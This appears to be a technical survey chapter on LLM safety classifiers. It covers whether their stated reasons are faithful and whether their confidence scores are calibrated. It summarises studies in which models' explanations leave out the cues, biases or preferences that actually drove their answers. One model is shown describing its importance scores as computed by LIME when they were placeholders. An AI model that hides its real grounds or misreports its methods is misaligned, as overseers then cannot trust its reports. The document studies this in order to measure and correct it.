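Liu, Huang and colleagues used an edit of this kind to expose a hidden ground in real safety classifiers. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests and asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge the main model's reply, which they had replaced with a single space. A blank reply can't break any policy, so the guards should have called it safe whatever the user had asked. This is the average probability they gave to "safe":

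| Guard | After safe requests | After unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

The reply was the same every time, so the difference in labels must come from the requests. Liu, Huang and colleagues conclude that the guards act as if they were judging the request even when their task is to judge the reply. These guards return only labels, so the experiment did not test any written explanations, but an explanation that blamed the reply would have been wrong.

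A guard needs the request to judge some replies, since "yes" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. That doesn't justify its verdict on a blank reply. But a blank reply is an odd input, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary replies. Even after safe requests, the guards gave "safe" only about 63% on average, while Llama Guard 3 gave it 98.8% when both the request and the reply were blank. An operator could repeat the test with the same polite refusal after every request, which would be more natural and would show whether the guard blocks the main model for refusing a dangerous request.

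In a related test, Liu, Huang and colleagues sent the guards a message consisting only of the word "unsafe". Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" fell from 90.5% for a blank message to 53.1% for this one, and the original Llama Guard's fell from 75.5% to 18.2%. The word breaks no policy, but it is the label these guards write for a violation, so they may partly be repeating it.

### Scoring explanations over many questions

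A single blocked question gives only one comparison between a reason and its grounds. Matton and colleagues, whose nursing example showed explanations that never mentioned gender, turned the comparison into a score for a whole set of questions. They treat each question as a collection of concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders. The causal effect of a concept is how far the model's answers shift when its value changes from $c$ to some other value $c'$, averaged over the set $A$ of alternative values:

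$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{c' \in A} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the concept, $Y$ is the model's answer, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with only that concept changed. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The invented numbers for the Python question give about 1.99 for changing the verb and 0.002 for changing the target.

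The second quantity is the explanation-implied effect, the share of explanations, for both the original and edited questions, that treat the concept as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness of a model's explanations on a question is the correlation between the two quantities across all the question's concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts that affect the answer most. A score of zero or less means that the concepts they cite do not reliably indicate which ones affect the answer most.

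Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question, write versions of the question with one concept replaced or removed, and judge which concepts each explanation presented as influential. The model under test answered every version 50 times.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect, so Matton and colleagues estimated the effects together with a Bayesian hierarchical model. It assumes that concepts of the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though they may push the answers in different directions. The estimate for one question therefore moves towards the results from the others. They pooled the correlations in a similar way, because a question may contain only a few concepts (with just two, a correlation can only be 1 or −1). Pooling saves money and makes the averages steadier, but it is less suitable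 for investigating a single disputed block, because the estimate would come partly from other requests.

#### Hidden bias and a hidden safety rule

Matton and colleagues tested for social bias with 30 questions in which a model must choose between two people on very little evidence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is doubtful and the individual cases are more useful.

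In one question, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to decide who is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined. The two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the edit removed only the men's wealth, both models frequently picked the man who asked for help. The actions were still as ambiguous, so ambiguity alone can't explain why they had declined to choose. The mention of wealth had contributed, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid such judgements, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned it.

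These are general-purpose models, but a safety guard could easily make the same mistake. It might block a question for mentioning a social group, then give a reasonable-sounding reason unrelated to the group.

Swapping the two men's wealth also revealed a bias. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to say that the man who asked for help was incompetent when the question described him as rich, and its explanations did not give income as a reason.

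The 30 medical questions came from licensing exams, and the scores on them were lower, from 0.50 for GPT-3.5 to 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food and treatment, and asks for the best long-term care. For Claude, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept (0.32) but never appeared in its explanations. Her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, appeared in all of them. A doctor reading these explanations would think that the vital signs mattered far more than they did.

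### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

Matton and colleagues took their social-bias questions from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), the origin of much of this work. Turpin and colleagues also planted cues in prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other grounds. Planted cues are convenient for testing because the tester knows exactly what was added and can run the question with and without it to see whether it mattered.

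Later studies measure how often reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also varied by kind of hint. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged only 35.5% of the influential "consistency" hints. Small differences between studies mean little, because three ways of grading the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

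In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress these acknowledgements, but they may just leave them out, as final answers omit much of the chain of thought. Either way, an operator who keeps only a guard's short reason and discards its chain of thought may lose most such acknowledgements.

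Where a cue appears also affects how often a model's reasoning acknowledges its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views. They used a stricter measure than earlier studies, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the preference. When answers followed the preference, every model's reasoning stated this decision less often if the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than if the same text was in the user's message. The reasoning also stated it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary spelled it out. A guard that checks agents reads a lot of tool output, so its reasons may also fail to mention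 how that output influenced its decision, though the study didn't test any guards.

Telling the models to be open about their sources did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in concealment between tool output and user messages for seven of the 15 models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models concealed more when the preference was in the user's message.

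Disclosing more of what influenced a verdict doesn't make the verdict better. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a model that answers questions about images received misleading suggestions on 49 scenes. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be wrong, the cases in which the model followed the suggestion without mentioning it fell from 39 to 5. The model still made 43 errors, the same number as before. Such disclosure would help a reviewer see what caused the errors, but the reviewer would have just as many to correct.

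### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne and colleagues object that cue tests only work on models that fall for the cues, and newer models do so less often. In their own test of whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, the observer is another language model. It sees the original question, the answer and the new question, and predicts the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. Their score, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible:

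$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used five observer models and 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The second question in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, so no artificial edits were needed. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which is an NSG of 11% to 36.5%.

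Much of this gain does not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also gave the observers explanations by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this consistent advantage as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decisions. But the advantage is small, perhaps because models that agree on an answer often agree for similar reasons.

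Highly misleading explanations made up 5–15% of the total. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men, though an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car go straight again.

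This is compatible with the hidden biases that Matton and colleagues found, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still leave out a ground that matters in a few cases. Suppose a guard blocks requests for weapons instructions, states this as its reason, and also blocks almost anything in Welsh. The stated reason would help an observer predict most of its verdicts. If 2% of requests were in Welsh, leaving out the language could lower average accuracy by at most two percentage points, and an auditor who looked only at the average would probably miss the bias against Welsh.

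The results also depend on the choice of questions. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Matton and colleagues deliberately chose questions that could lead a model to rely on something it would leave out of its explanation, whereas most of the medical and business questions in the other study give little reason for such an omission. Safety verdicts are arguably closer to the moral dilemmas. An operator could check by running the same test on a guard, giving reviewers a verdict with or without its reason and having them predict the verdict on a similar request.

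### Training a model to name what influenced it

The guards discussed earlier learned from reasons that supported the correct label. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used counterfactual tests to produce the training examples instead. They masked each word of a text in turn and measured how far this lowered the probability of the model's own answer $\hat y$:

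$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

The model learned to give the word $w$ with the largest effect as its explanation. In the Python example, a guard would learn to answer "kill", even though that is a poor reason for its decision.

They trained two older models, the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu-2, on three tasks: classifying the sentiment of tweets, classifying the topic of news items, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. To explain an answer, the model named the word it gave as the reason, returned the text with that word blacked out, or changed a word to try to reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if the corresponding edit to the text changed the model's answer.

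Training helped in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on tweets, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when it had to name the word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it had to reverse the answer. Many answers don't depend on any single word, which helps explain why the first result is low. Even the word that masking had picked out as the most influential changed the answer in only 30% of a sample of training tweets.

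The gains transferred only partly. A model trained to name words for tweets also improved on the other two tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 points, but models trained in the other two styles did poorly on new tasks. Learning one style often improved explanations in another, which suggests that the models learned more than a fixed format. Doi and colleagues did not test safety judgements or explanations in free prose, so it is still unknown whether the method would work for a guard's stated reasons. A guard's developer could build the training examples fairly easily, because the examples require only the guard's own probabilities.

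### Whether explanations are worse when the verdict is wrong

People mostly read a guard's reasons when they suspect a mistake, so it matters whether explanations are less faithful in those cases. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared explanations of correct and mistaken decisions on a task far from safety. Models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed in two shops. Each model ranked the records' features by importance. The researchers then removed the top-ranked features step by step and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. A low score means that performance fell quickly, which indicates a more faithful ranking.

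Claude 4.6 Sonnet's explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong. The gap was 0.47 with a plain prompt and 0.48 when the model reasoned step by step, but only 0.09 when the prompt included ten worked examples. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 showed almost no gap. Part of Claude's gap could come from the measure, because removing the cause of a mistake should improve performance. But the measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the other two models were scored the same way. Because one of the three models was affected, it is sensible to test a guard's reasons separately on its known mistakes instead of assuming they are as faithful as its other reasons.

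The study also compared these explanations with methods that produce a ranking by repeatedly changing the input. Those methods were significantly more faithful for all three models, and equally so for right and wrong answers. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had produced their importance scores, GPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME, an established method of this kind, and gave the formulas. In several answers it described the numbers as placeholders or as the result of a rule of thumb.

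### Where counterfactual tests go wrong

An edit can change more than the tester intended. Replacing "kill" with "stop" removes a violent word but also a piece of programmers' jargon. Rewriting a message in another dialect changes its vocabulary and often its length. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated in this way, and that GPT-4o made some errors in its edits. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. A guard's reaction to a text no one would write is poor evidence of how it treats real users. Using several different edits for the same feature helps, because they are unlikely to share the same side effect.

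Changing one feature at a time also misses the cause when any one of several features is enough to trigger the decision. Suppose a guard blocks any question that contains "kill" or "attack", and a user asks "How do I kill a process that attacks my server?" Replacing either word leaves the other, so the guard blocks both edited versions and neither word appears to matter. Replacing both at once would reveal the cause, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 100-word request has 100 single words to change and 4,950 pairs.

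Repeating each test multiplies the computation again, and detecting small effects takes many repeats. If the tester can see only verdicts, the invented probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88 would produce about 45 and 44 blocks in 50 runs, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. The drop to 0.05 would be obvious after a few runs. Fifty runs are therefore enough to find a feature that controls the verdict, but not to prove that a feature has no effect.

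Teofili and colleagues reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten with a hybrid method that uses the model's own explanations to choose which features to change, then tests only those. It was nearly as faithful as the full search. A tester could likewise use a guard's stated reasons as a list of what to edit first. If dialect isn't among those reasons, though, the tester has to add it by hand.

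## Measuring whether the classifier's confidence can be trusted

A stated reason doesn't show how close the decision was. A classifier can label "How do I kill a Python process?" unsafe and cite harm to a living being, whether it gave the prompt a 52% or a 98% probability of being unsafe. A reviewer would want to know the probability, because a verdict at 52% could easily have been "safe" instead.

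A reviewer can use a confidence score to judge how likely a verdict is to be right, provided the score has good *calibration*, meaning that about nine in ten of the verdicts a guard gives with 90% confidence are right. An operator can check calibration with labelled examples, so it is much easier to test than the faithfulness of a reason. But good calibration doesn't show that the reasons are faithful, since a well-calibrated guard could still block the Python question because of the word "kill" and give another reason.

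### From label tokens to a probability

In the previous section's formula, the probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between the guard's scores for its two labels, $z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2.2 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%. The guard's confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so a 30% probability of "unsafe" means 70% confidence in "safe".

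The formula ignores every other token the model could have written. If the two labels together had only a tenth of the total probability, the model was probably about to write something else, and the ratio between them means little. Some guards have more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba, can label a text "controversial", and the operator has to decide whether that counts as safe or unsafe before computing a score.

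### Expected calibration error

Write $\hat y$ for the verdict, $y$ for the correct label and $\hat p$ for the confidence. A guard is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Nobody can check this for every possible value of $p$, so testers sort $N$ verdicts into $M$ groups with similar confidence. For each group $B_m$, they compare the share of correct verdicts, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

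$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is the calculation for ten invented verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.15 |

The ECE is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.19$, or 19%. This guard is overconfident in both groups.

A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. If 90% of requests are safe, a guard that labels everything "safe" with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches no unsafe requests. ECE also doesn't show whether the guard was overconfident or underconfident. And it depends on the labels, so if a benchmark's policy differs from the guard's, the disagreements count as errors.

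### The first broad measurement

Liu, Huang and colleagues, whose experiment with blank replies showed guards judging the request instead of the reply, carried out the first broad study of calibration in safety classifiers. They tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. On requests, WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 14.4%, and the original Llama Guard had the highest, at 28.5%. On replies, the averages ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark. The main problem was overconfidence. On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

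ECE varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On requests disguised to get past safety training, it detected harm with an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%. ECE also varied with the model that wrote the reply. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, though these sets contained only 62 and 33 replies.

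A high ECE can also come from underconfidence. Llama Guard 3 missed just one of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, yet its ECE there was 7.6%. That miss can account for at most one percentage point, so the model must have been less confident than its accuracy justified.

#### Why blocks and allowed requests need separate checks

A single ECE can also hide a large difference between the two verdicts. On the Aegis dataset, which has 126 safe and 233 unsafe requests, Llama Guard 3 blocked 2.4% of the safe requests and missed 43.3% of the unsafe ones. These figures imply that about 98% of its blocks were correct, but only 55% of its "safe" verdicts were. A reviewer could therefore trust high confidence in a block far more than high confidence in a "safe" verdict.

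On ordinary traffic, the guard's "safe" verdicts would instead be more reliable than its blocks. If only 1% of requests were unsafe and the guard's error rates stayed the same, 99.6% of its "safe" verdicts would be correct but only 19% of its blocks would be, because there would be so many more safe requests to block by mistake. A guard that was well calibrated on a benchmark full of harmful requests can therefore be badly overconfident about its blocks in use.

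An operator should measure calibration on labelled examples from their own traffic, separately for blocked and allowed requests. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 30 blocked ones, so it is better to draw a sample from each group.

### How newer classifiers do

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 guards on seven datasets. One of them, PHTest, consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The last column of the table is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the guard gave the correct label. It penalises confident mistakes heavily, with a wrong verdict scoring 3.0 at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%.

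| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 8.8% | 15.1% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 10.9% | 23.8% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 12.6% | 30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 12.7% | 7.0% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 13.8% | 23.5% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 25.8% | 65.4% | 0.63 |

Newer guards aren't reliably better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 did worse on average than Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4's ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its negative log-likelihood is more than three times as high, so it gave wrong verdicts with near-total confidence much more often. Negative log-likelihood therefore matters as well as ECE for operators who plan to act on very confident verdicts.

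Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard, the guard in the first row, estimates how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and if it were "safe", instead of predicting the label from the text. It then turns the difference between the two log probabilities into a probability. They argue that this forces the guard to account for the whole text and not just a suspicious phrase. That may be why it is better calibrated, but the paper doesn't establish this. They compared their method with ordinary label prediction by the same network, but reported only detection scores, not calibration.

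Published ECEs are hard to compare across papers. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot requests, Liu, Huang and colleagues found an ECE of 14.5%, while Lek and colleagues found 7.7%. The gap is far wider for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where Lek and colleagues found 28.8% and *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used the guard's strict mode, which counts "controversial" texts as unsafe. *UNIGUARD* probably counted them as safe, since it also reports a much higher F1 for the same guard and dataset (78.8 against 66.1). If so, the guard looked well or badly calibrated depending on how the "controversial" texts were counted.

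### Correcting the scores after training

An operator can improve a guard's calibration without retraining it. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested three ways to adjust an existing guard's probabilities. All three require access to those probabilities but differ in what other data they need.

*Temperature scaling* divides the label scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\hat p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})/T}}$$

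If $T$ is above 1, the probabilities move towards 50%. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes about 81%, and 65% becomes about 58%. In the example with ten verdicts, the ECE would fall from 0.19 to about 0.07. The operator needs labelled examples to choose $T$, and usually picks the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on them. Temperature scaling never changes which label is more probable or how the requests rank from least to most suspicious.

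*Contextual calibration* needs no examples. The operator gives the guard a blank text, records the probabilities of the two labels, and treats any preference for one label as bias. For each real text, the operator divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank text, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Batch calibration* divides each label's probability by that label's average probability over a batch of unlabelled texts from the intended use, instead of by its probability for a blank text.

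This table gives the average ECE, in per cent, for some of the guards:

| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, requests | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, requests | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| WildGuard, requests | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| WildGuard, replies | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
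| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Temperature scaling was the safest of the three methods. It lowered the average ECE on replies for eight of the nine guards and never did much harm on requests. Most of the gains were small, perhaps because Liu, Huang and colleagues chose $T$ on one dataset (XSTest) and applied it to all the others. Choosing it on just 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked much better, so labelling a hundred of one's own requests is well worth the effort. Llama Guard 3's ECE on requests from the WildGuardMix dataset was 20.5% without correction, 20.4% with the temperature from XSTest and 16.4% with the temperature from the matching examples. On replies, the temperature from XSTest raised its ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the one from the matching examples lowered it to 8.6%.

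Contextual calibration helped five of the six guards that judge requests, but it raised the ECE of seven of the nine guards on replies. It failed with WildGuard because it treated a correct answer as a bias to remove. WildGuard gives a blank request, which is harmless, a 99.5% probability of being safe. Contextual calibration therefore divides the probability of "safe" by 0.995 and the probability of "unsafe" by 0.005, so a request that WildGuard considers 2% likely to be unsafe ends up at 80%. This lowered WildGuard's ECE on the harmful requests in HarmBench from 6.3% to 0.1%, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most requests are safe.

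Batch calibration raised the average ECE on requests for all six guards. It has a similar flaw, because it treats a guard's average lean over the batch as a mistake. If every text in a batch is harmful and the guard correctly gives "unsafe" an average of 95%, the correction turns a typical score of 95% into 50%. Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so there the correction would raise correctly low scores toward 50%. An operator should not use this method without checking that the batch contains a reasonable mix of safe and unsafe texts, which requires labels.

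### Training a guard to be less confident

A guard can be well calibrated on the kind of text it was trained on but badly calibrated on anything else. Pham and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of between 2% and 9% on ordinary requests and replies, but between 39% and 49% on logs of agents' actions and on two benchmarks that require judging behaviour against a supplied policy.

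To address this, they took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in other formats: a longer conversation, an agent's log, and a log of several agents working together. They then retrained the guard, and named the result UniGuard. One part of the training compares the guard's confidence in one version of a case, $c_i$, with the probability $r_i$ that it gives, on average, to the correct label for other versions of the same case. If $d_i = c_i - r_i$ is the difference between the two, the penalty for that version is

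$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{over}}\,(d_i - \delta)^2 & \text{if } d_i > \delta \\ \lambda_{\text{under}}\,(d_i + \delta)^2 & \text{if } d_i < -\delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line penalises overconfidence and the second penalises underconfidence. Training reduces the average penalty. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ to 0.2, $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ to 0.1 and the tolerance $\delta$ to 0.05. Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent's log but gives the correct label only 60% when the same case appears as a plain request. The penalty is $0.2 \times (0.95 - 0.60 - 0.05)^2 = 0.018$. If the guard were instead at 60% on the log and 95% on the plain request, the penalty would be 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more heavily because a person can review a verdict that is too cautious, whereas a confident wrong one may go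 unreviewed.

The loss greatly improved calibration on the unfamiliar formats and barely affected detection. The table gives the ECE, in per cent:

| Version of the guard | Agent logs (ATBench) | Supplied policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Supplied policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 49.2 | 41.4 | 39.5 |
| UniGuard without this loss | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 |
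| UniGuard with Thermometer instead | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| UniGuard | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

Thermometer, an earlier method, trains a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature. Its results came close to UniGuard's, and it doesn't require retraining the guard, so it may be more practical for many operators.

The formula can miss a confident error because it compares confidence in whichever label the guard chose for one version of a case with the probability of the correct label in other versions. If the guard is 95% confident in the wrong label for one version and gives the correct label a 95% probability for the other, the penalty is zero. The ordinary training on labels, which runs alongside, has to correct that mistake. Each training batch also held only two versions of a case, so $r_i$ came from a single comparison. The method evidently works despite this, at least on these three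 benchmarks. But good calibration did not ensure good verdicts, since UniGuard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench was only 64.8.

Another approach is to train a guard to score different wordings of the same text alike. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that this reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35–40%. The ECE of Granite Guardian models, which started out better calibrated, stayed about the same.

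### What written reasoning does to confidence

In a reason-first guard, the probability of the label, $p(v \mid x, r)$, depends on the reasoning $r$ written in that run. If the reasoning ends with "this request is harmful", the label will almost certainly be "unsafe", so a probability of 0.99 mostly reflects that the label follows from the reasoning. It doesn't show how likely the guard was to write that reasoning, or whether the reasoning is right.

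In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and compared its scores with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, most of the probabilities it assigned to "unsafe" were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, many more were between those values.

Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one safe request, the probability from an untrained version of the model rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all the safe texts that the model wrongly blocked rose in the same way. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only cases that ended in a block, where the probability had to finish high. The overall spread of scores doesn't have this problem.

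Extreme scores make it hard to separate correct verdicts from mistakes. Chegini and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold so that the guard blocked no more than 1% of safe texts, then counting how many unsafe texts it caught. The trained model caught 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning raised its overall accuracy. QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the texts rank by score.

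Dongbin Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a reason-first guard for text and images were at zero or one. The guard was therefore fully confident in nearly every verdict, which makes its expected calibration error (ECE) roughly equal to its error rate. Such a guard is well calibrated only if it is almost never wrong. Na's own guard, which returns a probability without writing anything, had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. The two guards have different underlying models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

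### Averaging over several reasonings

The probability that an operator actually wants takes account of all the reasoning the guard might have written:

$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(v \mid x, r_k)$$

The sum on the left has a term for every possible text, which is too many to compute. The approximation on the right is the average result of running the guard $K$ times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

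Suppose a guard writes out its reasoning about the Python question ten times. In seven runs it takes the python for an animal and ends with a 0.99 probability of "unsafe", and in the other three it recognises the programming language and ends with 0.01. The average probability is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01$, or about 0.70. An operator who saw only one run would see a nearly certain verdict and no sign that the runs split seven to three.

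Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the guard's true rate is 70%, the result will typically be off by about 14 percentage points; with a hundred runs, it would be off by about 5. The estimate also depends on how randomly the guard picks its words, since a guard that always picks the most probable word writes the same reasoning every time.

The larger limitation is that guards tend to repeat their mistakes. Na resampled the reasoning of the guard for text and images and found that two runs disagreed on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Two runs on a request like the one above would disagree 42% of the time, so at most about 6% of the texts can be split that evenly. For most inputs, even those the guard gets wrong, the average will stay close to zero or one however many times the operator runs it.

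Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found the same with a text-only guard. Resampling changed the majority verdict on 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. Its average confidence was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. Na concludes that the guard settles its verdict before it writes the reasoning. That would explain why resampling changes so little, and is further evidence that the written reasoning often has little effect on the verdict. The similar confidence at both points doesn't fit easily with the steep rise that Chegini and colleagues found, but both results can be right, because Chegini and colleagues looked at mistaken blocks and used the model's own label probabilities.

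An alternative that takes less compute is to average one score produced without reasoning and one produced with it. Chegini and colleagues tried this on a related task, using QwQ-32B to detect answers that the supplied documents didn't support. On questions about Covid-19, with at most 1% false alarms, the model caught 26.6% of the unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average. They did not report the ECE of the combined score or try it on safety verdicts. Neither of Na's papers measured whether averaging over several reasonings improves a guard's calibration. An operator would therefore have to test both methods on labelled examples.

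### Confidence that the model states itself

Some services return only text, without token probabilities. Pham and colleagues, for example, could not compute an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they lacked those probabilities. Researchers can instead ask the model how confident it is, but an answer such as "95%" is also generated text, and it need not match the model's accuracy or the probability it assigned to its label.

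Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared that confidence with the label's token probability. Both measures put the texts in a similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8 (1 would be identical order). The values themselves could still differ, since the order would match perfectly even if every stated confidence were 20 points above the token probability.

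The stated numbers were much less useful for separating safe texts from unsafe ones. With at most 1% of safe texts blocked, this is the share of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B caught:

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

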